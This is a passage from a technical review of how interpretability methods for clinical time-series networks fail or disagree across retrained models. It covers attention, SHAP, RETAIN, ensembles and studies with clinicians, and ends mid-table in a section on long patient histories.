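Most of these tests cover one prediction per patient, but an alarm in intensive care may update its prediction throughout the stay. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applied 14 interpretability methods to a transformer that predicts every five minutes whether the patient's circulation will fail in the next 12 hours. A seven-day stay has 2,016 steps and 231 variables. With one score per variable at each step, a single prediction can have 465,696 scores, and a full set for every prediction in the stay has about 939 million. There is no established rule for combining these scores into one explanation.

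Yadav and Subbian plotted the scores for two patients. The scores from gradient, Shapley and deletion methods differed sharply between two consecutive predictions only five minutes apart. The gradient and Shapley methods attributed the predictions mostly to the latest measurements and almost not at all to earlier ones. This resembles the fading in LSTMs, but the network here had no recurrence. RETAIN's scores changed more smoothly, but large ones mostly appeared only after the circulation had already failed.

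Yadav and Subbian recommend masks like Dynamask and the related ExtremalMask because these two methods gave smooth maps with higher scores before or near the onset. But Dynamask can penalise jumps between time steps, so the smoothness may reflect this penalty more than the network. Yadav and Subbian didn't delete the highlighted inputs to see whether the predictions changed.

Abrupt changes in a map aren't necessarily wrong. If the network relies mainly on the latest measurements, a faithful map should change when they do. The task covers only patients whose circulation hasn't yet failed. Both patients were already in circulatory failure at the steps that Yadav and Subbian compared, so the maps explain outputs that the task leaves out.

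The transformer can't use later measurements when it makes a prediction, so their correct score is zero. Yadav and Subbian report that maps from several deletion and shuffling methods nevertheless showed later measurements influencing the prediction. Because this correct score is known even in real data, other researchers could use it to check any method on a network that reads only the past.

The methods also explain different things. Integrated gradients explain the prediction at one chosen time. Dynamask, as Crabbé and van der Schaar define it, fits a single mask to preserve all of the predictions together. A low blood pressure reading could be the most important input for an alarm at 3 pm and still get a low score in a mask for the whole week. To find out why the alarm sounded, a doctor needs an explanation of the 3 pm prediction, or of its increase from an earlier prediction.

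## Tests that retrain the same network and compare explanations

To test whether a network's explanations stay the same after retraining, researchers train one architecture many times on the same data and change only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the other chance choices in training. They then compare the networks' explanations of the same patient's record. A deletion test can't make this comparison because it examines only one trained network. The comparison matters to hospitals that retrain their models, because a doctor who saw creatinine ranked as the most important variable last month may see heart rate ranked first this month, although nothing about the patient has changed.

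### Why equally good networks can disagree

Suppose that nearly every patient with hypertension in the training data takes lisinopril, and nearly everyone without it doesn't. Three simple additive models could then learn these contributions to the log-odds:

| | Hypertension | Lisinopril | Both codes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Model B | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model C | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

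All three models give the same risk to a patient with both codes, so their AUCs on similar patients will be almost equal and training will do little to favor one over another. Their explanations differ, but each is correct about its own model. Deleting lisinopril changes nothing in model A and lowers the log-odds by 0.6 in model B. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

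Two networks with the same AUC can predict different risks for the same patient. If one predicts 20% and the other 60%, their explanations ought to differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) therefore compares SHAP explanations only where the models' predictions agree, although it varies the type of model and not just the seed.

### A thousand LSTMs with attention

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained an LSTM with attention 1,000 times on clinical time series with many variables, each time from a different random start. The tasks were to predict death and to group patients by severity. For the same patient, the attention scores varied significantly across the 1,000 networks. Plots of the weights showed that the networks didn't consistently attend to the same variables at the same times, such as heart rate at 3 pm. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention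 is unreliable as an interpretability tool for clinical decisions based on such data.

This is good evidence that a doctor shouldn't read one network's attention map as a fact about the patient, but weaker evidence that the thousand networks relied on different measurements. Two networks can have different attention weights and identical contributions, as with RETAIN's visit weights. And if the weights apply to hidden states, one network may attend to 3 pm and another to 4 pm while using much the same information. Comparing contributions or deletion effects across the networks would be more informative.

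The instability had already appeared in clinical text. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained LSTMs and convolutional networks with ten seeds each. Most of the tasks, including diabetes and anemia, came from Jain and Wallace's work in the debate over attention. Researchers in that debate had deliberately searched for alternative attention weights, but here changing the seed was enough to produce them. Across all the tasks, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed from one seed to another.

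The diabetes task had some of the least stable attention, though the ten LSTMs were similarly accurate (87.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points). Its long discharge summaries probably repeat the same facts, which would let each network rely on different words.

Madhyastha and Jain used Jaccard distance to compare the top 20% of words. This is the share of distinct words across two lists that appear on only one. If two lists of ten words have six in common, 8 of the 14 distinct words appear on only one list, so the distance is 8/14, or 57%. Other explanation methods were unstable too. Gradient-based scores varied about as much as attention on the diabetes task, and LIME was unstable on two sets of non-medical texts.

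### Telling networks apart by their explanations

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured agreement in a different way. They trained a logistic regression to guess which of two networks had produced an explanation. If $M$ is its accuracy for one pair of networks, the consistency of the explanations is

$$C=1-\text{average over pairs of } 2\,|M-0.5|$$

Guessing at random ($M=0.5$) gives a consistency of 1, and a perfect classifier gives 0.

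They varied the seed, the order of the training data and the dropout rate, which is the share of units that training randomly switches off. Their data were handwritten digits and chest X-rays, so the results don't directly concern patient records. For networks that detect fluid in the lungs on an X-ray, consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. Consistency was similar whichever of the three settings changed. One digit network scored 0.05 with different training orders, 0.06 with different seeds and 0.09 with different dropout rates.

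Watson and colleagues compare the 0.33 with 0.94 for support vector machines, an older method. The 0.94 comes from the digits, where single networks scored between 0 and 0.07, so the gap on the same data is even larger. The gap is unsurprising because training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so the seed has little effect on the result.

A follow-up study, *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022), included an LSTM trained on MIMIC-IV patient records to predict death, with ten seeds and ten training orders. The consistency of its SHAP explanations was 0.024, meaning the classifier could tell two LSTMs apart about 99% of the time.

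This result may be less serious than it sounds, because the measure reacts to any systematic difference. If one network always gives creatinine +0.50 and another always gives it +0.51, a classifier can separate them perfectly, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a doctor. The measure can also miss large differences. Suppose network A ranks creatinine first for half of the patients and heart rate first for the rest, while network B does the reverse. The two sets of explanations look the same overall and the consistency is 1, yet the networks disagree about the top-ranked input for every patient. Comparing the top-ranked inputs patient by patient, as Madhyastha and Jain did with words, comes closer to what a doctor would notice.

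### The kidney injury networks

D'Amour and colleagues compared retrained networks by changing the records and observing how the predictions changed, without using an explanation method. Their data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the networks predicted every six hours whether a patient would have a kidney injury within 48 hours. They trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three recurrent designs, including the LSTM. The normalised areas under the precision-recall curve were all between 34.6 and 36.6.

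Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine. For most patients, staff measure it in the morning as part of a large routine panel of blood tests. Patients who need closer monitoring also have tests at other hours, often in a smaller panel. The hour of a test and the tests that accompany it are therefore informative, apart from the results. D'Amour and colleagues moved whole records to a different time of day, and in a second version also removed the blood tests outside a basic panel of seven.

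Performance fell and varied more among the 15 networks, especially when both changes applied. D'Amour and colleagues then compared two LSTMs that differed only in their random seed. The changes substantially altered the risks both networks predicted, but one network was far more sensitive than the other. The changes also pushed some risks across the alarm threshold, in either direction, but mostly for different patients and times in the two networks.

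The difference in sensitivity is direct evidence that the seed affects which inputs an LSTM relies on, because the test used no attribution method that could have added noise. The small overlap between the flipped decisions is weaker evidence. Decisions flip most easily when the predicted risk is near the threshold, and two networks could have different patients near it even if both relied equally on the time of day. The altered records are also unusual, as in deletion tests. Still, the effect of removing an input can evidently differ between LSTMs with the same accuracy.

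### Different evidence or a noisy method

When two explanations differ, the networks may use different inputs, as models A and B do. The explanation method may also be noisy, giving different results for the same network. SHAP, for example, usually relies on random samples. Changing one source of randomness at a time can separate these two causes.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran this experiment on four tabular datasets. They first retrained the model with different seeds while keeping SHAP's settings fixed, then kept one trained model and gave SHAP different random samples of background records. Retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations on the two small datasets (392 and 988 people), but SHAP's sampling caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 people each). This is probably because models trained on more data have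 less room to differ, while the sampling noise remains.

The noise can be large enough to mislead. On one large credit dataset, two SHAP runs on the same transformer ranked different features first 43% of the time. The scores changed little, but several were so close that small changes reordered them. On the small datasets, the usual top feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs. None of the models was recurrent, and the seed for SHAP didn't control all of its sampling, so these proportions may not hold for an LSTM applied to patient records.

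Attention weights, gradients and RETAIN's contributions involve no sampling, so the same trained network and record always give the same numbers. The disagreement in attention that Yadav and Subbian found must therefore come from the networks. Watson and colleagues tested SHAP by altering the input and comparing the actual change in output with the change the explanation implied. The errors were small, and they concluded that the networks caused the disagreement. That is plausible, but a small average error doesn't show how much two SHAP runs on the same network would differ.

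In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 small feedforward networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. They made sure the SHAP values had converged, but the networks' explanations still disagreed.

Yeo and colleagues kept fixed a network that predicts death in the MIMIC-III clinical data and retrained only their sparse autoencoder, using three seeds. The patterns it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 across seeds, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Training an explanation method therefore adds variation even when the network stays the same.

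Even without noise, equal decisions leave a lot of room for different explanations. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that for any yes-or-no classifier there is another that gives the same answers but has almost arbitrary gradients, except close to the decision boundary. Suppose two networks flag patients whose creatinine is above 130, and a positive score means a flag:

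| | Score below 130 | Score from 130 to 190 | Gradient at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (creatinine − 130) / 10 | (creatinine − 130) / 10 | +0.10 |
| Network 2 | −creatinine / 20 | 10 − creatinine / 20 | −0.05 |

Two networks can flag the same patients even if a small rise in creatinine raises one network's score and lowers the other's. The theorem concerns only the yes-or-no answers. If two networks gave the same probability for every possible record, their gradients would be equal. Agreement on real patients doesn't guarantee this, because a gradient also depends on the network's output for similar records that may not belong to any patient. Black and colleagues found that retrained credit-risk models shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

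*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats a small overlap between the top-ranked inputs as evidence that equally accurate models base their decisions on different inputs. Deleting each network's top-ranked inputs and rerunning both networks would test this inference. If networks A and B really use different inputs, deleting A's top inputs should change A's prediction more than B's, and deleting B's top inputs should change B's prediction more than A's. If the rankings differ only through noise, deleting either set should change both networks' predictions by about the same amount.

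### What an average over networks describes

The most common way to reduce variation between seeds is to average the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble. If a contribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds, its average over ten independent networks has a standard deviation of 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. Halving that takes forty networks.

Ley and colleagues found that plain ensembles aligned explanations but needed an impractically large number of networks. To reduce the number of networks they had to train, they either added random noise to each trained network's weights and averaged the results, or sampled new networks along a path between two trained ones on which the training error stays nearly constant. Combining the two methods improved agreement up to fivefold over a plain ensemble with the same number of trained networks. But they trained their networks without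 dropout or weight decay, which may have made single networks disagree more than usual.

Black and colleagues let the ensemble abstain when its members' votes are too evenly split. With ten networks and a 5% significance threshold, at least nine must agree for the ensemble to give a yes-or-no answer. In most cases their ensembles abstained for 1% to 5% of people, and simple averaging doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. Ensembles don't always improve consistency much. In the study by Watson and colleagues, an ensemble of three X-ray networks had a consistency of 0.34, compared with 0.33 for single networks.

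The averaged explanation can describe the deployed model accurately if the hospital deploys the whole ensemble, but it may be wrong for a single member. If the ensemble averages its members' log-odds, its integrated gradients, exact Shapley values and deletion effects are also the averages of its members' values, given the same baseline. The same holds for RETAIN's contributions. For example, an ensemble of models A and B gives hypertension and lisinopril +0.3 each, and deleting either code lowers the ensemble's log-odds by 0.3. But if the hospital runs only model A to save computing time and still shows the averaged explanation, lisinopril is shown as contributing +0.3 even though it does not affect model A's output.

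Averaged attention weights can mislead even when the hospital runs the whole ensemble. Suppose one network gives a visit a weight of 0.9 and a score of 0, and another gives it a weight of 0.1 and a score of 4. Multiplying the average weight of 0.5 by the average score of 2 gives a contribution of 1.0, but the visit's actual contribution to the ensemble is the average of 0 and 0.4, or 0.2.

Madhyastha and Jain instead averaged weights within a single training run, updating the average after every training step and starting each new pass through the data from it. This produces one network, so an explanation of it describes the deployed model, and predictions take no more computation than before. On the diabetes task, the LSTMs' average accuracy stayed at 87.7% and its standard deviation fell from 1.44 to 0.60 points. The convolutional networks lost 1.5 points of accuracy on the same task. Attention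 also became more similar across seeds, though far from identical.

### Uncertainty for each score

Averaging relevance scores across networks hides how much the networks disagree, but the disagreement can be displayed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020) trained several networks independently and computed the standard deviation of their relevance scores at each time step. Suppose five networks score one hour at 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and another hour at 1.0, 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Both hours average 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.40, so a doctor would have reason to trust only the first hour's average.

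Yadav and Subbian's *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* gives each variable at each time a score and an uncertainty, and favours pairs with high scores and low uncertainty. It estimates the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the calculation with randomly chosen units of the network switched off. This avoids training many networks, but the variations all come from one trained network and may all rely on inputs that a retrained network would not use.

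The spread in an input's score across random seeds shows whether another training run would highlight the same input. It doesn't measure uncertainty about what the deployed network did, because a single RETAIN model's contributions are exact. A small spread also doesn't show that the score is justified, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

Hwang and colleagues describe a method that is stable but inaccurate. Summarising SHAP's background records as a few clusters made repeated runs agree much better. But on the large credit dataset, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations differed clearly in their top three features from those that used all the background records. They recommend reporting the whole spread of explanations over repeated runs. One SHAP run for 9,000 people took them about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

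### Penalties during training

Watson and colleagues tried to make networks agree while they learn. They trained ten networks together with a classifier $D$ that guesses which network produced an explanation, and rewarded the networks for fooling it:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_i\Big[\text{prediction error of network } i-\beta\times\text{error of } D \text{ on its explanations}\Big]$$

The final model averages the ten networks. The improvement in consistency came at very different prices:

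| Task | Consistency, single networks | Consistency, with penalty | Performance, single networks | Performance, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-IV (LSTM) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| Breast tumours | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Raised blood sugar (HbA1c) | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1 | 72.3 |

Performance falls by almost 11 points on the blood sugar task, although Watson and colleagues call the loss slight. The LSTM loses little performance but also benefits little, because a classifier could still tell two of the new ensembles apart about 95% of the time. The method also requires an explanation from every network in every pass through the training data.

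The ten LSTMs give consistent explanations only when averaged. A single LSTM picked at random from the trained group had a consistency of 0.013, lower than that of ordinary LSTMs, so a hospital can't run just one of the ten and keep the benefit. Averaging the last ten saved versions of an ordinary LSTM's weights is much simpler and seems to have worked better, with a consistency of 0.153, although Watson and colleagues write that such averaging didn't help. Consistency alone doesn't show that the network with averaged weights still predicts well.

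A penalty on disagreement also doesn't make the shared explanation medically sensible. Explanations can match because every network ignores a useful input or relies on the time of day. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging models isn't guaranteed to help either if some of them rely on the wrong signals. They suggest adding constraints based on knowledge of the task. In a preliminary test, they removed the timestamp from the kidney network's inputs, and it predicted just as well on ordinary test data. But such a constraint requires someone to know in advance which input shouldn't matter.

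## What case readings and clinicians' judgements show

Doctors often know which inputs should matter for an outcome. Most papers on interpretable networks show the explanations for a few patients, or a list of top variables, and cite their agreement with that knowledge as evidence. Choi and colleagues did this for RETAIN with a single heart failure patient. In *DeepMPM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) likewise offer a case study as evidence that their attention LSTM, which predicts death in MIMIC-III, gives users insight into its behaviour.

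### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows medicine, whether or not it is faithful to the model. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. For example, if a network predicts heart failure mainly from the number of recent visits, the faithful explanation is "six visits since October". A cardiologist might mistake this for a fault.

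It is still worth checking whether the top-ranked variables make medical sense, because this can reveal gross errors. If the top variable for heart failure is the patient's record number, something has gone wrong with the data, the network or the explanation method. A sensible list is evidence against such errors, but it doesn't show that the network used the listed variables, because an explanation method that simply favoured well-known risk factors would also produce a sensible list.

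Three sensible-looking explanations are much stronger evidence if researchers drew the patients at random than if they picked them for display. If explanations looked sensible for only one patient in five, a test set of 1,000 would still contain about 200 good examples to pick from, but three patients drawn at random would all have sensible-looking explanations less than 1% of the time.

Clinicians tend to prefer plausible explanations. In interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Fan and colleagues instead insist that the inputs an explanation names must influence the prediction, and accept that the explanation may offer no immediately useful insight.

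### An attention LSTM in intensive care

Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, give an unusually frank reading of their own cases. They trained LSTMs on 56,841 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, with one step per day for up to 14 days and up to 225 inputs. For each day, the networks predicted whether the patient would have sepsis, have a heart attack, or receive the antibiotic vancomycin. These are the results when the networks had data only from earlier days:

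| Next-day prediction | AUC | Alarms that were correct | Positive days detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.876 | 50% | 57% |
| Heart attack | 0.823 | 2% | 68% |
| Vancomycin | 0.833 | 60% | 61% |

The heart attack network gave 49 false alarms for every correct one. Kaji and colleagues trained it only on patients who had a heart attack at some point in their stay, because it learned nothing useful otherwise.

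The attention acts on the inputs before the LSTM reads them. For each variable $k$, with $x_k$ for its values over the 14 days, the network computes

$$a_k=\mathrm{softmax}(W_k x_k),\qquad y_k=a_k\odot x_k$$

and passes $y_k$ to the LSTM. This avoids the problem of weights on hidden states that already mix several inputs, but the weights are still hard to interpret. Each variable's weights sum to one over the days, however much or little the variable matters. If heart rate has a weight of 0.07 on every day and ranitidine, a stomach drug, has 0.60 on day 3, ranitidine ranks higher on day 3 even if the LSTM then almost ignores it. The softmax also covers the whole stay, so in a map of a complete stay, the weights before a heart attack can depend on what happened after it.

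Kaji and colleagues show maps for three patients. The maps highlight nitroglycerin on the day of the heart attack, ranitidine and the antibiotic ceftriaxone before the sepsis, and two blood pressure drugs and another antibiotic, cefepime, before the vancomycin. All of these inputs are medically connected to the outcome.

Their account of the average maps shows how easily such connections can be found, since similar reasoning could explain almost any drug in the list. Attention has no sign, so they suggest that diastolic blood pressure matters for sepsis either because a fall may signal shock or because a rise may signal the fluids that treat it. They also suggest that warfarin may matter because doctors stop it in severe infections, and that lisinopril and furosemide, which lower blood pressure, may matter because doctors often give them to septic patients with low pressure, although such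 patients would seem the least likely to need them.

### Why a faithful explanation can be of little use

Kaji and colleagues concluded that their networks had learned to use doctors' decisions. They had removed troponin, the blood marker that defined a heart attack, from the heart attack network's inputs, and vancomycin from the vancomycin network's inputs. But nitroglycerin still indicated that a doctor suspected a heart attack, and other antibiotics indicated that a doctor was treating an infection. They write that a model based on such inputs would "simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them".

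They didn't delete these drugs and rerun the networks, so the maps alone don't prove that the predictions depended on them. But suppose the predictions did. A doctor suspects an infection at nine in the morning and prescribes cefepime. The network then predicts vancomycin for the next day, and the explanation highlights cefepime. The prediction may be right and the explanation faithful, but the doctor learns nothing new, because the prediction rests on the doctor's own suspicion. A prediction would have been useful at eight, before anyone suspected an infection, but the network would have had no cefepime prescription to rely on then.

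The explanation is more useful to the people who build the model. They can see from it that a high AUC may partly measure how well the network detects decisions already made, and that its performance may drop in a hospital with other prescribing habits. Removing every drug from the inputs wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the tests a doctor orders also reflect what the doctor suspects.

### Lists of top variables

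Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*, adapted this attention so that the weights sum to one over the variables within each hour, which makes it possible to rank the variables. Their LSTM used data from the first ten hours of intensive care to predict death within a week among 10,616 patients with heart disease. Its AUC was 0.790, compared with 0.779 for a logistic regression.

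The top ten variables included two drugs that raise blood pressure, two markers of kidney function, age, male sex and oxygen saturation. Gandin and colleagues call the list "in line with the clinical experience". They also found a correlation of 0.61 between the attention weights and the sizes of the regression's coefficients. This suggests that the attention weights carry information about which variables predict death. It doesn't show that they describe how the LSTM combines those variables, because the LSTM can offset a small attention weight by giving the same variable large weights in its own matrices.

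Gandin and colleagues then compared two patients with similar conditions, one who survived and one who died. The attention maps were much the same, with oxygen saturation getting the most attention in both. The survivor's saturation was very low only in the first hour, while the other patient's never recovered. Gandin and colleagues build a convincing explanation from this, but a doctor could see the difference in the chart's measurements without the attention map.

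Sheikhalishahi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) made a more systematic comparison in *An interpretable deep learning model for time-series electronic health records*. They predicted the onset of delirium, a state of acute confusion, 12 or 48 hours ahead in 22,840 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III and eICU. Their network has one attention layer over the variables and another over the hours, followed by a bidirectional LSTM. Its AUC was between 0.69 and 0.87 depending on the task and database, about 0.01 to 0.03 below that of the same LSTM without attention.

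They compared the ten variables their attention model ranked highest with the top ten from integrated gradients, sampled Shapley values and guided backpropagation, and with clinical opinion. They report that their model's list includes most of the other methods' top ten. But the network had only 21 inputs, and two random lists of ten out of 21 share 4.8 variables on average. In the published lists, the attention rankings share an average of 5.5 variables with the other methods, barely more than chance, while the three other methods share an average of 8.3 with one another.

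The lists also differ on the most important variable. Mechanical ventilation ranks first in 11 of the 12 lists from the attribution methods but in none of the eight attention lists, four of which leave it out of the top ten.

The agreement with clinical opinion is even weaker evidence. Critical care clinicians had selected the 21 inputs as relevant to delirium, so a random ranking would also have put medically sensible variables at the top.

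### The RetainVis design study

Kwon and colleagues went beyond static lists with RetainVis, a tool built around RetainEX. The tool lets users edit a record and adjust the contributions of its codes. Medical experts helped design it, but they were also co-authors, and the user in the published case study is a fictitious data analyst.

Jane examines 3,724 Korean insurance patients with heart failure and selects a group of 564 with an average predicted risk of 97%. The diseases that contribute most are narrowed coronary arteries, hypertension and stroke-related disease, all known to accompany heart failure. Some contributors are less expected. For 230 patients, one is a diagnosis from Sasang medicine, a traditional Korean system that divides people into four types. Kwon and colleagues cite research on Sasang types and heart disease, and for an older group they cite a possible link between heart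 disease and diseases of the oesophagus. The model may have found real associations, but few codes would fail a check that requires only a published suggestion of a link.

Jane then looks at a patient whose heart failure the model missed, predicting a risk of only 7.6%. The record contains hypertension and other relevant codes, but also serious injuries to the head, body and leg. She deletes the injuries and the related drugs, moves some visits closer together, asks for higher contributions from four codes, and retrains the model. The predicted risk rises to 60%.

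This shows that users can change the software's predictions, but not that the correction was right. Jane changed the codes, dates and model together, so the result can't show whether the injuries had caused the error. She also knew that the patient had developed heart failure, and the same steps could raise the predicted risk of a patient who never develops it. The injuries she deleted were real events in the patient's history.

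Kwon and colleagues conclude that the tool helps users explore records and form hypotheses, and that people should be able to steer such models. They acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether the tool helps anyone solve a problem. Two experts had doubts. One said that doctors would have to check every contribution score, which could add to their work instead of helping them decide. Both wanted something simpler that would show a few things worth discussing, with justifications only on request.

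### RETAIN against one physician

Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives*, compared RETAIN's predictions with a doctor's. They used standardised nursing notes from the first three days after ovarian cancer surgery to predict a stay of ten days or more. They developed the model on 320 patients and tested it on 34 later ones. A gynaecological oncologist with 15 years of experience read the medical notes of the same 34 patients and predicted which of them would stay that long. RETAIN's AUC was 0.81 and the oncologist's was 0.58.

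The published percentages allow a closer look at the result:

| | Long stays found, of 9 | Short stays wrongly flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 4 | 0 |
| Physician | 4 | 7 |

The AUCs exaggerate RETAIN's lead over the physician, because the physician answered only yes or no while RETAIN could rank all 34 patients by risk. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the shares of long and short stays correctly identified, which gives the physician (44% + 72%)/2 = 58%. Scoring RETAIN's yes-or-no answers the same way lowers its AUC from 81% to 72%. The physician also did not see the patients and worked from old notes, which were different from those the model used.

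The physician never saw RETAIN's contributions, so the comparison tests accuracy, not explanations. Han and colleagues interpreted the contributions separately and found that the note "confirmed by a doctor" was one of the most influential. Patients with long stays had more of these notes (5.8 on average, against 3.1). As in intensive care, the model seems to have detected that the staff were already worried.

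### Why a contribution is not a treatment effect

Another influential note recorded painkillers from a patient-controlled pump. In the 34 test patients, the note lowered the predicted risk of a long stay, with an average contribution of −0.076 for short stays and −0.030 for long ones. It tended to appear a few hours later in patients who stayed long. A reader might conclude that giving patients the pump earlier would send them home sooner.

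The model's equations don't support that conclusion. Suppose a hospital performs 100 simple and 100 complicated operations, and the pump has no effect at all on the length of stay:

| Operation | Patients | Early pump | Risk of a long stay, with or without the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 80 | 10% |
| Complicated | 100 | 20 | 50% |

Of the 100 patients with an early pump, 8 + 10 = 18 have a long stay, compared with 2 + 40 = 42 of the 100 without one. If the record doesn't show which operations were complicated, an accurate model should predict an 18% chance of a long stay for patients with the pump and 42% for those without. On the log-odds scale, the pump contributes −1.2 compared with its absence, and deleting it from the record raises the log-odds by 1.2. Both numbers describe the model correctly, but giving the pump to another patient would not change that patient's chance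 of a long stay.

If the record listed the type of operation, the model could learn that the pump itself makes no difference. But real records never contain everything that influenced a doctor's choice, and the contributions don't show what is missing. Estimating the effect of a treatment requires a randomised trial, or a study that accounts for why some patients received it.

A useful drug can look dangerous when a model associates it with a bad outcome, as with norepinephrine in the alerts that Hardt and colleagues studied. In RetainVis, the heart drug bisoprolol was among the top contributors to predicted heart failure risk. Stopping such a drug because of this association could harm the patient.

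### Experiments with clinicians

Few experiments have compared clinicians' decisions with and without explanations from a model that reads patient records over time. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues ran one with a recurrent network (*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, 2022). The participants were 28 healthcare workers, mostly nurses and only five of them doctors. They read the histories of two patients and estimated each patient's chance of a heart attack. They then saw the network's predictions, with an explanation for only one of the patients, and could revise their estimates. The explanation highlighted in colour the past diagnoses that had influenced the network, and added diagnoses missing from the history that would have changed its prediction.

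The study measured the weight of advice. With $I$ for the first estimate, $F$ for the final one and $A$ for the network's advice, it is

$$\frac{|F-I|}{|A-I|}$$

The weight was higher with an explanation, at a median of 0.31. At that weight, a participant who started at 40% and saw the advice "heart attack", which counted as 100%, would move to about 59%.

But Panigutti and colleagues used only patients whose heart attacks the network had correctly predicted, so more trust was always an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. An explanation that made every prediction more persuasive, right or wrong, would have had the same result.

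Two other studies measured the quality of the decisions. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose plus an explanation. Their choices improved slightly when compared with an expert panel's doses, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. With so few clinicians, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

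In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The system uses a bidirectional GRU to follow a patient's risk over many visits and lists the measurements that matter most. With AICare, the clinicians reported a lower mental workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same as without it, so the added confidence isn't clearly a benefit. AICare also shows predictions, comparisons with other patients and advice written by a language model, so the study can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

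Senior clinicians in that study took slightly longer and examined the data more actively, often to challenge the prediction. Junior clinicians interacted less and used the system to organise their analysis. If this pattern holds, junior clinicians, who are less able to spot a wrong explanation, may also do less to check it.

*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, reports a randomised study with written cases. Predictions without explanations improved clinicians' estimates of survival but didn't change key decisions about palliative care referrals or end-of-life planning. An explanation would have to do more than improve those estimates to affect such decisions.

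Asking clinicians to rate explanations is easier than measuring decisions, but the ratings can be unreliable. In *TRIAGE* (2026), two clinicians rated 120 written explanations from language models that predict risk from irregular measurements. Their agreement was 0.61 for helpfulness but only 0.11 for correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings also didn't reflect the quality of the predictions. In a small test in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), an endocrinologist judged patients' risk before and after reading a language model's explanations, and never changed a judgement. The paper takes this as a sign that the explanations aren't unduly persuasive, but it could equally mean that they weren't useful. Some of the explanations sounded plausible but emphasized weak or irrelevant signals.

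Clinicians may also look at explanations only in some cases. A participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open an explanation if the predicted risk seemed wrong, but probably not if it matched their own impression. This saves time, but when the doctor and the model make the same error, such as underestimating a patient's risk, the doctor has no reason to open the explanation that might reveal it.

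## What long and varied histories do to explanations

Choi and colleagues illustrated RETAIN with a patient who had ten visits, and a doctor can read the contributions of ten visits in a minute. The average patient in Wornow and colleagues' data has 1,364 events. A longer record takes more time to read and also changes the contributions themselves. This section first describes four such effects (forgetting, competition, repetition and volume) that follow from arithmetic alone. It then covers the experiments on long records, most of which measure predictions rather than explanations.

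### Forgetting

An LSTM's forget gate shrinks what the cell already holds at each step. If the gate value is always 0.99, 37% of an early signal remains after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. Keeping half of the signal for 1,000 steps would require a gate value of about 0.9993.

The number of steps depends on the data format as well as the patient. The patients in the RETAIN study had about 54 visits with three codes each. If the network takes one step per visit and every gate is 0.99, 59% of the first visit's signal survives to the last visit. If it takes one step per code, the same history has 162 steps and only 20% of the first code's signal survives.

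The gates in a real LSTM vary with the input, so the network can learn to keep them very close to 1 during routine events and retain an old diagnosis. We can use the arithmetic to work out how precise the gates need to be, but not what a trained network has forgotten.

### Competition

Attention weights sum to one, so every additional visit competes for a share. Suppose one visit's score exceeds the scores of the $n-1$ others by $d$, and the others are all equal. Its attention weight is then

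$$\alpha=\frac{e^d}{e^d+n-1}$$

and it holds half of the attention when $d=\ln(n-1)$.

| Visits or events | Lead needed for half of the attention | Weight with a lead of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
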